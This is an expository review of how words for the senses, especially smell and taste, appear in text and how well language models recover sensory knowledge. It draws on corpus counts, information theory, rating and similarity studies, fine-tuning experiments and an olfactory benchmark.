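*Vision dominates in perceptual language* (Winter, Perlman and Majid, 2018) compares how often words tied to each of the five senses appear in a large collection of film subtitles. The study used 1,123 English words that native speakers had rated from 0 to 5 for how strongly they experience each word's meaning through each sense. "Yellow" scored 4.9 for sight and close to zero for the rest. Psychologists call such ratings sensorimotor norms. The researchers assigned each word to its highest-scoring sense, then counted how often the words most exclusive to each sense appeared in the subtitles, using up to ten adjectives, ten nouns and ten verbs for each sense.

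| Sense | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | Average uses of each exclusive word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 205 | 336 | 102 | 12,841 |
| Sound | 68 | 42 | 71 | 5,503 |
| Touch | 70 | 14 | 101 | 4,653 |
| Taste | 54 | 6 | 13 | 1,504 |
| Smell | 26 | 0 | 13 | 939 |

Sight has more words than any other sense, and each word also gets more use on average. If people talked about all the senses equally, the words for a sense with a larger vocabulary would each be rarer. Sight ranked first in all seven collections of British and American English tested, and in fiction, newspapers, magazines, academic writing and speech. The balance between the senses did not shift substantially across two centuries of American texts.

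Majid estimates from these figures that English speakers would meet sight words 208 times as often as smell words, because there are 16 times as many sight words and each is used about 13 times as often. Using a later list of almost 40,000 words, of which 74% are mainly visual and under 1% mainly about smell, Majid raises the ratio to 1,768. This figure is shaky because it assumes that the gap in use measured on a few strongly sensory words also holds for thousands of words that count as visual only because sight got the highest rating. A direct count is easier to trust. In nearly 8 million words of first-person writing about England's Lake District, researchers found 28,445 descriptions of sights, 1,480 of sounds and 78 of smells.

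English writers often use smell words figuratively. Lang, Shi and Jing-Schmidt (2025), in *Beyond smell*, studied eight of these words, including "stench", "reek" and "fragrance", in a large collection of web text and found that writers readily attach them to abstract nouns, as in "the stench of corruption". Majid also mentions a finding that English smell words are mostly figurative. So the raw counts, low as they are, overstate how much people write about actual smells.

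### Finding smell words automatically

Rating studies cover only the words on their lists. A newer method finds words in the text itself. Researchers pick seed words such as "smell", "odor" and "aroma", collect the sentences tied to them, and look for other words that appear there unusually often. *A parosmia severity index based on word-classification predicts olfactory abilities and impairment*, a paper about distorted smell, describes two measures from Iatropoulos and colleagues for sorting the results. The olfactory association index is high for "smelly" and low for "sharp", which also applies to knives, corners and sounds. The olfactory specificity index is high for "flowery", which fits few odours, and low for "strong", which fits many.

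Thomas Hörberg's team used this approach to identify 243 English words that are much more closely tied to smell than English words in general. As Hörberg notes in *Smell words differ primarily in terms of pleasantness and edibility* (2022), the approach didn't require anyone to smell or rate anything.

In *AromaGen*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the method while designing a neck-worn device that mixes smells on request. Their web collection held 2.97 billion tokens, and 92,120 of its sentences were tied to smell or taste seed words. At 25 tokens per sentence, that is less than a thousandth of the text. Even at that rate, a collection of ten trillion tokens would contain about 310 million such sentences, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The search also misses sentences that describe a smell without a seed word, such as "the milk had turned".

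Reviews contain some of the richest material. Hörberg, Kurfalı and Olofsson (2025), in *Chemosensory vocabulary in wine, perfume and food product reviews*, compared about 68 million words of English reviews by experts and consumers. The wine vocabulary mainly separates the qualities of white wine from those of red, and the food vocabulary separates drinks from solid food and savoury from non-savoury products. Pleasantness matters in all three vocabularies, but less than it does in English smell words generally. People who write about smell and flavour for a purpose seem to record more than whether they liked them. This habit isn't limited to English. Zushi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *A new systematic collection and classification of odour words*, gathered 617,208 sentences about odours from Japanese reviews of food and household goods.

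Reviewers don't always describe the smell itself, though. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Smells*, Gunn (2026) studied 2.4 million words from the perfume site Fragrantica. Many reviews are plain, such as one that compares a perfume to raspberries and powdered sugar. Another reviewer, who found a perfume cold, described an expressionless woman in a white fur coat washing her hands in a New York hotel bathroom. Gunn concludes that reviewers convey smell mainly through association, and that when they name the source of a smell, they also draw on its other qualities. A reader learns something from the hotel bathroom scene, but it's hard to say how much of it is about the perfume.

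### What goes without saying

People mostly write what they think is worth saying, and researchers call the resulting distortion reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) notes that "people murder" is more likely to appear in English text than "people breathe", because everyone already knows that people breathe. A program that took the frequency of phrases as the frequency of events would rank murder as more common than breathing.

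Colour is convenient for measuring the effect because researchers can ask people what colour things are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had online workers rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 basic colours. They then counted the colour words directly before each object's name in Google's collection of scanned books. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". The names of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, came after a colour word 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. For the one-colour objects, the most common colour word in the books matched people's top choice only 44% of the time.

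Paik and colleagues then tested text-only language models of the day by having them complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". On average, the models' answers correlated at about 0.63 with the word counts but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, had more accurate colour information. The researchers took this as support for Bender and Koller's view that training on text alone limits understanding.

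A year later, tests of much larger text-only models overturned part of that result. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on the same objects. After five worked examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM chose the right colour for 82% and 81% of the one-colour objects. The researchers examined ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, calling picnic baskets red. As models grew, they matched people's ratings more closely, while their match with the word counts levelled off or fell.

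So the books did contain the information that bananas are yellow, but counting pairs of neighbouring words lost it. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may use longer passages, or may have learned that a sentence with "most" in it describes the usual case. They also point out that choosing among 11 colour names doesn't show a grasp of the whole colour spectrum. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) tests how strongly GPT-4 links concepts, some of them quite abstract, to colours across the whole range, including colours with no common name.

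More text doesn't always help. In a study of models that learn from captioned images, Kamath and colleagues found that captions rarely describe where things are, how many there are, what is missing, or what happened before. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in one web collection of images actually describe a spatial relation, while 3.2% contain the word "black". On tests covering these four topics, the openly available models scored on average 54 percentage points below people, and neither more data nor bigger models closed the gap.

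Their explanation for the difference from colour is that black shoes and a black horse share a visible colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model needs many more examples of "before" than of "black". Smell words may have the same problem, since their meanings also seem to shift with context. People also have even less reason to mention ordinary smells than ordinary colours. They write about a gas leak or a rented flat that stinks of smoke, but rarely about the smell of their own hallway, which they have usually stopped noticing.

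### Languages with little writing

How often people talk about smell also varies between languages. Majid notes that the noun "smell" is three times as common in Thai as in English. In everyday conversation across 13 languages, verbs for smelling were generally rare, but they ranked much higher in Semai, a language of Malaysia, and in Cha'palaa. A model trained on text can learn from such conversations only if someone transcribes them.

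Few languages have enough speakers to produce much text. Majid puts the number of living languages at about 6,500, and the median language has fewer than 1,000 speakers. If a thousand people each wrote a thousand words a day for a year, they would produce 365 million words, or about 0.004% of a ten-trillion-word collection. Real communities of that size write far less, and many write nothing in their own language. The automatic search for smell words also needs a large body of text. Stockholm University's *Basic olfactory terms*, a project on whether languages organise smells in similar ways, applies it to English, Swedish, Italian and Thai.

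A model has therefore probably learned what it knows about Jahai smell words from English. Linguists' papers explain what each word typically describes, and a model can repeat that or reason from it. But a list of typical sources gives the model much less to learn from than the many thousands of ordinary sentences in which English speakers use "musty".

### The most that text can pass on

Information theory puts a limit on all of this. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If an odour *S* has several possibilities with probabilities *p*, the uncertainty is

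H(S) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Four equally likely odours give 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The information that a text *T* carries about the odour is the amount by which reading it reduces the uncertainty on average:

I(S; T) = H(S) − H(S | T)

Now suppose that a sensation leads to text, that the text leads to a trained model *M*, and that the model has no other source. The information that the text and the model hold jointly about the odour can be split in two ways:

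I(S; T) + I(S; M | T) = I(S; M) + I(S; T | M)

The second term on the left is the information the model would add for somebody who already had the text. It is zero because all the model's information about the odour came from the text. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(S; M) ≤ I(S; T), which means the model can't hold more information about the sensation than the text does. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

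The limit is less strict than it may sound. *T* is the whole training text, including chemistry tables and typed-out instrument readings, not only what people say when they sniff a jar. A model can also combine facts from different places to work out something that no single writer stated, as the large models may have done with bananas. The limit no longer applies in this form once the model has another source, such as photographs or a gas sensor.

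### Shared names and inconsistent names

Suppose one jar is picked at random from four that hold banana, rose, petrol and smoke. Everybody calls the banana "fruity", the rose "flowery", and both petrol and smoke "stinging". Half the time the answer is "fruity" or "flowery", which identifies the jar. The other half it is "stinging", which leaves two equally likely jars, or one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so the names carry 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the jar. Codability is perfect here, since everyone agrees on the name for each jar, but more answers would not help separate petrol from smoke because people describe both the same way.

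Now suppose a jar is equally likely to be pear or melon. People call the pear "fruity" 60% of the time and the melon "fruity" 40% of the time, and otherwise they say "sweet". One answer of "fruity" moves the odds from even to 60:40 in favor of pear and reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.97, so each description provides only about 0.03 bits. But a thousand independent descriptions of the same jar would include about 600 uses of "fruity" if it was the pear and about 400 if it was the melon. These counts typically vary by around 15 by chance, so a reader who guessed from the total would be wrong less than once in a billion times.

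This works only if the text shows which descriptions belong to the same source. If the answers for both jars were mixed together without labels, half would be "fruity" and half "sweet", which is also what a single fruit would produce if people called it "fruity" half the time and "sweet" the other half. Perfume reviews usually meet this condition because Fragrantica files each one under a named perfume, though anyone who collects the reviews without the page title loses that link. The descriptions also have to be independent, because a thousand reviewers who all repeat the manufacturer's blurb add little to the first.

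Researchers can meet both conditions on purpose. American Scientist's *Systematizing Scents* reports on a project in Germany that sent 1,200 young adults kits of small vials and collected open-ended descriptions as well as answers on standard terms. Each kit held eight scents drawn at random from a set of 74, plus two that were the same for everyone, so each of the 74 went to about 130 people. In the pear and melon example, 130 descriptions would be enough to guess the right jar about 99 times in 100.

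Disagreement among speakers is therefore a smaller obstacle than distinctions that no one writes down. The petrol and smoke example somewhat overstates the problem, because people write whole sentences as well as names, and somebody has surely compared the two. More is lost when a difference has no name and nobody thinks it worth a sentence, such as the difference between the smells of two neighbours' houses. Asking people can recover some of what they leave out. Kamath and colleagues found that, for the same pictures, some instructions led caption writers to mention number and position two to three times as often as other instructions did. The same might work for smell, if the person writing the instructions knows which differences to ask about.

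## What language models recover about each sense

Training text limits what a text-only model can learn about a sensation, but a model may learn far less than the text allows. Researchers have used two main methods to measure how much models learn. Some ask a model how similar two colours, tones or flavours are and compare its answers with people's. Others give it a word and ask how strongly people experience the word's meaning through each sense. Models from around 2023 did surprisingly well at comparing colours and tones, but rather badly at rating words for anything to do with the body.

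### Comparing colours, tones and flavours

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) begins with an imaginary expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have vanished, leaving only a huge archive of text. How much of the inhabitants' perceptual world could the expedition reconstruct? The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer the same question about humans.

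Each prompt began with a sentence on the kind of things to compare and another explaining a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Three pairs with human ratings followed, then a new pair for the model to rate. The models received the stimuli only as text, with colours as hex codes such as #FF0000 for red, tones as frequencies, and tastes as names such as "salt" or "quinine" (the bitter substance in tonic water). The researchers averaged ten model ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with human ratings.

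| What people judged | Items | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The low scores aren't necessarily failures. The team collected its own human data for pitch and consonants and measured how well one half of the raters agreed with the other half. The correlation was 0.90 for pitch and only 0.46 for consonants, and GPT-4 did at least as well on both. The data for the other four came from older publications, and the team had no such benchmark for them, so it's hard to say how bad 0.54 is for taste.

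Hearing appears at both ends of the table, with pitch at the top and timbre at the bottom. This suggests that the scores depend at least partly on how much the description gives away. A frequency *f* tells a reader exactly where a tone lies on a piano keyboard:

p = 12 log₂(*f* / 440) + 69

On the MIDI pitch scale, a tone of 262 hertz is 60 and a tone of 523 hertz is 72, so they are 12 semitones, or one octave, apart. Someone deaf from birth could do this calculation and correctly predict that tones far apart on the scale sound less alike. Similarly, a hex code lists the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, but the word "oboe" includes no measurement of the instrument's sound.

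Western listeners hear two tones an octave apart as more similar than tones slightly closer together. The models' similarity ratings also jumped at exactly one octave (12 semitones). Arithmetic on the two frequencies can't account for this jump, so the models presumably learned it from writing about music. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic relations.

The taste data came from people's mistakes. Participants in an older experiment tasted ten flavours and sometimes named the wrong one, and the researchers converted these confusions into similarities:

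s(x, y) = √( p(y | x) · p(x | y) / ( p(x | x) · p(y | y) ) )

Here p(y | x) is how often people answered *y* when they had tasted *x*. For example, if people call salt "salt" 80% of the time and "MSG" 10%, and call MSG "MSG" 50% of the time and "salt" 40%, the similarity is √(0.1 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.5)), or about 0.32. To match the human data, a model has to predict how often people confuse salt with a salt substitute, and few people have written about that.

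Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether a model's colour naming depends on the language of the prompt. They showed 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers 330 colour chips and asked them to choose from 15 names. GPT-4 did the same task in each language, with hex codes in place of the chips. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and GPT-4 made roughly the same division when prompted in Russian. But in English, it used "turquoise" as the main name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for the human participants.

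### Rating words for each sense

The sensorimotor norms behind the English word counts covered only about a thousand words. For the much larger Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words, again from 0 to 5, for six senses and for actions of five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, or sensation from inside the body, such as hunger.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave the human raters' instructions to four models from 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini). The models kept replying that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience". The models were then predicting how a panel of people would answer, which they could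 in principle learn from text.

Researchers compared language models' ratings of 4,442 words with people's ratings on the 11 Lancaster scales, which cover senses and movements. They also used seven scales from another set of norms that don't ask about a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which orders the words from lowest to highest rating and compares their positions. The models' rank correlations with people were above 0.5 on most of the seven non-sensory scales, but clearly weaker on the senses and movements.

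Since people also disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues tested whether each model resembled an individual person less than two people resemble each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movements. All six of those sensory and movement comparisons involved GPT-4.

They also used representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between items in two systems. Suppose people rate pasta 3 for smell and 4 for taste, noodles 2 and 4, and roses 4 and 0. If each word's two ratings are plotted as a point, the distance from pasta to noodles is 1, from pasta to roses about 4.1, and from noodles to roses about 4.5. Now suppose a model rates pasta 3 and 3, noodles 3 and 4, and roses 4 and 1. Its distances are 1, about 2.2 and about 3.2. Three of the model's six ratings differ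 from people's, but its distances are in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Xu and colleagues did the same with thousands of words, using all six senses together, then all five parts of the body, then the seven non-sensory scales.

By this measure, agreement with people was more than 0.2 lower on the senses than on the non-sensory scales for Google's models, but only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for OpenAI's. Agreement about movements was at least 0.2 lower for both companies' models. The researchers suggest that people write about movement less, or that knowing about movement depends more on having a body.

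### Why the results seem to conflict

The two kinds of test measure different things, even when they concern the same sense. In the similarity study, all three models correlated with people above 0.6 on colours. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.36 between GPT-3.5's sight ratings and people's for 3,611 of the Lancaster words. Judging how similar red is to purple depends on knowing about colours, whereas rating how strongly people experience "justice" by seeing depends on knowing how a panel of raters uses a scale from 0 to 5 for words of every kind.

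The studies also gave the models different amounts of help. Marjieh and colleagues included three real human ratings in every prompt, partly so that the models would reply with numbers. These ratings also show roughly how people use the scale. This matters because a model that has learned that flowers smell stronger than hammers can still score badly if it gives nearly everything a 3. Xu and colleagues gave the models the instructions and a list of words.

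GPT-3.5 seems to have had this problem. Lee and colleagues found that it rated words 2.59 for smell on average, while people rated them 0.47. For touch, its average was 3.97 and people's was 1.21, and its ratings correlated with people's at about −0.1, no better than guessing. GPT-4's averages were much closer to people's, and its touch ratings correlated with theirs at 0.70.

The scoring methods add to the difference between the two studies' results. Marjieh and colleagues compared averages with averages, which cancels out many of the quirks of individual raters. In their stricter tests, Xu and colleagues compared models with one person at a time, so even a perfect predictor of the average person would score lower.

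### Knowledge that a plain question doesn't bring out

A low score may mean that a model never learned something, or that the question didn't bring it out. One way to tell these apart is to train the model on the rating task and then test it on new words. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of a particular task. Each example paired a word and one of the 11 Lancaster scales with the human rating as the correct answer. The 2,358 words produced 25,938 examples.

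The researchers then tested the model on 1,572 different words. Before fine-tuning, its arrangement of the words had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the human arrangement, and its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, slightly worse than guessing. After fine-tuning, the arrangements' correlation rose to 0.72, and the model's ratings correlated above 0.8 with people's on 7 of the 11 scales. Fine-tuning also cut the average error in its ratings from very roughly 1.6 points per scale to about 0.4.

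The test words weren't in the training examples, so the model can't have learned directly from fine-tuning how strongly people see or smell them. It may have learned general rules, such as that foods score high on taste, but it could apply such a rule to a new word only if it had already learned that the word names a food. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from better use of what the model had already learned. Training on Dutch words also raised the score on English words to 0.58, which supports this. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's agreement with people about movements also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

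Fine-tuning on a different task, multiple-choice questions about the senses, helped much less. Wu and colleagues found that the model's ratings barely improved, and on five of the scales they were no better than before. So a model that learns to express something in one format doesn't necessarily express it in another.

The best fine-tuned model scored lowest on taste, at 0.56, up from 0.36. Smell also improved less than most scales. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the human ratings, which were below 1 out of 5 for most words on both scales and so gave the model few differences to learn from.

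Models can also give very different results when they rate words than when they describe them. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave both tasks to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the rating task, the models scored 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best overall correlation with human ratings was 0.76, and the researchers estimate that a second panel of people would reach about 0.87.

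On the five sensory scales (colour, visual form, touch, sound, and taste and smell combined), the leading models averaged between 0.84 and 0.89. Most of the sensory weakness that Xu and colleagues found in 2023 models therefore seems to have disappeared from the leading models, although the questionnaire was different. Movement remained a problem, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 0.58 on the one scale about it and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12. Size made a large difference on the five sensory scales, where Google's open model Gemma 3 scored −0.09 with 4 billion parameters and 0.70 with 27 billion.

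In the description task, Chlapanis and colleagues gave the same models 293 abstract nouns and asked them for four things that came to mind for each. The example in the instructions was "sympathy", with the answers "hug, friends, joy, sun". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: things people can sense or do, feelings and other inner states, social situations, and verbal associations. About 32% of people's answers were inner states and 26% were verbal associations, compared with about 14% and 48% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

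The models were also poor at predicting which words bring sensations or feelings to people's minds. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while two panels of people would agree at about 0.97. To check whether the choice of words explained this, the researchers compared the tasks on the 93 nouns and the categories that appeared in both. The models reached 78% of the human level of agreement when rating these words and 32% when describing them.

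Other prompts didn't close the gap. Requesting 12 answers instead of four made little difference. Telling the models to recall personal experiences of the thing made their answers less like people's. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 but didn't improve GPT-5.4's. Training models to act as assistants may be part of the cause, since an open Qwen3 model scored 0.45 without that training and 0.36 with it.

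These were abstract nouns, so the result is little direct evidence of how models describe a smell. In a similar experiment on concrete nouns, the models' correlations with people were higher, between 0.36 and 0.53, but still well below the 0.92 or so expected between two panels of people. People who judge a model's grasp of a sense by what it happens to mention will likely underestimate what it can state when asked directly. Conversely, a model that rates "lemon" correctly for taste may not draw on that when it writes freely.

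Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two of the smaller Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features that people can often interpret. For most scales, they found a feature whose strength correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, including for some senses where the models' own ratings were poor. One of these features responded to edible foods. The researchers call the result exploratory, but it hints that small models hold information that their answers don't show. They used the same human ratings to pick the best match from many candidates and to measure how well it matched, which inflates the correlations.

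### Why scores for smell and taste are hard to read

Two studies from 2026 used similar methods but seem to reach opposite conclusions about smell and taste. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict the Lancaster ratings of more than 34,000 words and phrases from their embeddings, which came from older models trained only on text. Prediction errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for sight and hearing, so the researchers concluded that patterns of word use capture taste and smell well.

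In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from Mandarin speakers on the same 11 scales and predicted them from Chinese word embeddings. The rank correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.78 for sight and 0.39 for taste, the lowest of all the scales. They concluded that text conveys sight better than taste or smell.

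Both results can hold at once because most words have nothing to do with taste or smell. In the Chinese norms, over 80% of the words scored below 1 out of 5 on each. The average rating was 0.51 for taste and 0.59 for smell, compared with 2.71 for sight. An invented example with six words shows what this does to the scores:

| Word | Taste, people | Taste, model | Sight, people | Sight, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
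| breakfast | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| river | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| hammer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| window | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| promise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| theory | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Gupta and colleagues measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. For taste, the squared differences add up to 0.61, and dividing by six gives 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.70 for sight, so the model's error is about seven times as large for sight as for taste.

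The rank correlation, when no two words tie, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of words and *d* is the difference between a word's position in people's order and its position in the model's. For sight the two orders are identical, so every *d* is 0 and the correlation is 1. For taste, both orders put breakfast first, but the other five words are scrambled. The squared differences in position add up to 36, and 1 − 216/210 is about −0.03. By this measure the model is perfect at sight and useless at taste.

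The model predicts that breakfast has a taste and that the other five things have almost none. This gives it a low squared error, because nearly all the variation in the taste ratings is between breakfast and the rest. Rank correlation, however, gives equal weight to small differences, such as whether a river tastes stronger than a hammer. With about twenty raters per word, one person answering 2 instead of 0 moves the average by 0.1, enough to swap two neighbouring words. Much of the order at the bottom of the list is therefore noise, which a model can't predict.

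The Chinese predictions show the same pattern. They explained a fairly large share of the variation in taste ratings but ordered the words badly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal in the embeddings, which pulled the predictions towards the average and blurred the differences between words. For example, people rated the word for "breakfast" 4.5 for taste and 3.9 for smell, while the predictions were 3.0 and 2.3.

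A small error should also be compared with the error from always guessing the average rating for a sense. Across the words that Lee and colleagues studied, people's average ratings varied least for smell and most for hearing. On the 0-to-1 scale that Gupta and colleagues used, guessing the average would give a squared error of about 0.021 for smell, 0.027 for taste, 0.035 for sight and 0.044 for hearing. Smell and taste would therefore have the smallest errors even if the embeddings contained no information about the words. The embeddings do contain some, because the trained network had a smaller error than guessing the average on every sense.

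Gupta and colleagues then tried their network on made-up words. They asked 281 students which three of seven nonsense words best fitted a given sense. "Crilollering", for example, was supposed to suggest hearing. The students' choices followed the network's predictions for hearing, sight and taste, but there was no reliable link for smell or touch.

Rank correlations, for their part, need comparing with how well people agree. Lee and colleagues repeatedly split the human raters into two groups of ten and calculated the correlation between the groups:

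| Sense | GPT-4 with people | Ten people with ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Touch | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Smell and taste are GPT-4's worst senses in this table, but they are also the ones on which people agree least, and GPT-4 matches the human figure on both. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4 because its correlation is with the average of all the raters, which is steadier than the average of ten. A standard formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), estimates the agreement between two full panels of people at about 0.64 for taste and 0.72 for smell. So GPT-4 probably fell somewhat short on both, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

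A more basic limitation is that these ratings measure how strongly a word involves a sense, not what the sensation is like. "Rose" and "sewage" could both score 5 for smell. Only 19 of the 3,000 Chinese words had smell as their strongest sense, and only 70 had taste. A model can therefore do well on such a list by separating words for things that smell or taste from other words, even if it can't tell any two smells or tastes apart. Tests in which models compare and identify particular odours are a better measure of that ability.

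### Whether training on images helps

If text conveys sight imperfectly, adding images to training should improve a model's answers about sight. Xu and colleagues found some evidence of this. They treated GPT-4 and Gemini as models trained on images, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as their text-only counterparts. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely tied to sight, such as how easy a word is to picture. Across the 18 scales, how closely a scale was tied to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

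But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in far more than its training on images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's correlation with human judgments was higher than the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste. They credit richer training on text, since images can't explain the improvement in taste. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, an open text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

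Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later model that they treat as similar in size but that handles sound and video as well as images. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 on sight (0.44 against 0.69) and on touch, with little difference on smell and taste. It also tended to rate words as involving more senses than people did.

Fairer comparisons pair a text-only model with a version of it that was also trained on images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four such pairs on 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. One question asks which food is least likely to taste bitter, and another which fruit has the roughest skin. The versions trained on images scored an average of 2.3 percentage points higher. As one would expect, the gain was larger on questions about sight (about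 2.7 points) than on the rest (1.4 points), but both gains were small.

Chlapanis and colleagues compared two pairs of Qwen3 models on their rating task. The text-only version scored higher in both pairs, 0.70 to 0.52 and 0.51 to 0.46, though they warn that the versions may also differ in other parts of their training. These results broadly fit Chalmers's expectation that adding a sense won't improve written answers much when text already contains the information. The results don't show that images are useless to a model, because all of these tests use only words. Matching a word to a picture is a separate ability that depends on how well a model's text and image embeddings line up.

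In the study by Yang and colleagues, models had the most trouble with visual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got 69% of all questions right, while people got 86%. It scored 92% on hearing, touch, taste and smell, slightly above the human 88%, but 60% on sight, where people scored 85%. Most of the hard questions involved shapes and movement, such as which way the opening faces in the bottom half of a number 3 that has been cut horizontally. People can answer by picturing the 3, and hardly anyone has written the answer down.

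Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on questions like these raised its score from 58% to 79%. On questions about the properties of colours, its score rose from 57% to 100%, which suggests that the model already had most of the information it needed. On the three kinds of question about shapes, symbols and the body, it averaged 67%, compared with 91% for people.

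## How well language models reason about smell

Marjieh and colleagues left smell out of their six comparisons of human and model judgments. The most thorough test of what models know about particular odours is the Olfactory Perception benchmark, from *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026). Most of its 1,010 questions concern single chemical compounds, and the correct answers come from published experiments and industry catalogues. The researchers tested 21 model configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as how much it may reason before answering. None could search the web.

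### Eight kinds of question

Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting scored highest overall, at 64.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, at 52.7%. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current ones may well do better.

| Task | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Best of any model (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this compound smell at all? | 175 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 50 |
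| Which of four words best describes it? | 175 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 25 |
| Which of two compounds smells stronger? | 175 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 50 |
| Which of two compounds smells more pleasant? | 175 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 50 |
| Which of 138 words describe this compound? | 100 | 38.9 | 42.2 | |
| How alike do two mixtures smell, on a four-step scale? | 100 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 25 |
| Which receptors in the human nose does it activate? | 80 | 51.1 | 52.8 | |
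| Which of four foods or objects gives off these compounds? | 30 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 25 |

The overall score is a plain average of the eight task scores, so the 30 questions about foods count as much as the 175 about pleasantness. If every question counted equally, Claude Opus 4.6 would score about 68%.

Two of the tasks ask for a list, and the score for a list gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × correct picks / (words picked + words that apply)

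A catalogue describes the compound 2,3-dimethylpentanal as "ethereal" and "green". Gemini 2.5 Pro picked ten words, including "green", and scored 2 × 1 / (10 + 2), or about 0.17. OpenAI's o3 picked seven words, none of them in the catalogue, and scored 0. But both models chose "malty" and "chocolate", so they may have been reasoning from similar compounds that do smell that way. The catalogue may also leave out words that fit, because it lists only those that somebody wrote down.

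For the pleasantness task, people had rated each compound from 0 to 100. Each pair contains one compound from the upper half of the ratings and one from the lower half, at least 10 points apart. In one pair, people rated ethyl hexanoate 79.2 and 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde 29.7. The paper prints three models' answers for this pair, and all three are correct. Every configuration scored between 70% and 75% on the task.

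The models also tended to fail on the same pairs. All 21 configurations got the same 104 of the 175 right and the same 25 wrong. If each had erred at random about a quarter of the time, there would almost certainly be no pair that all of them missed. The models therefore seem to have learned some of the same errors about which smells people like, presumably because they were trained on much the same text.

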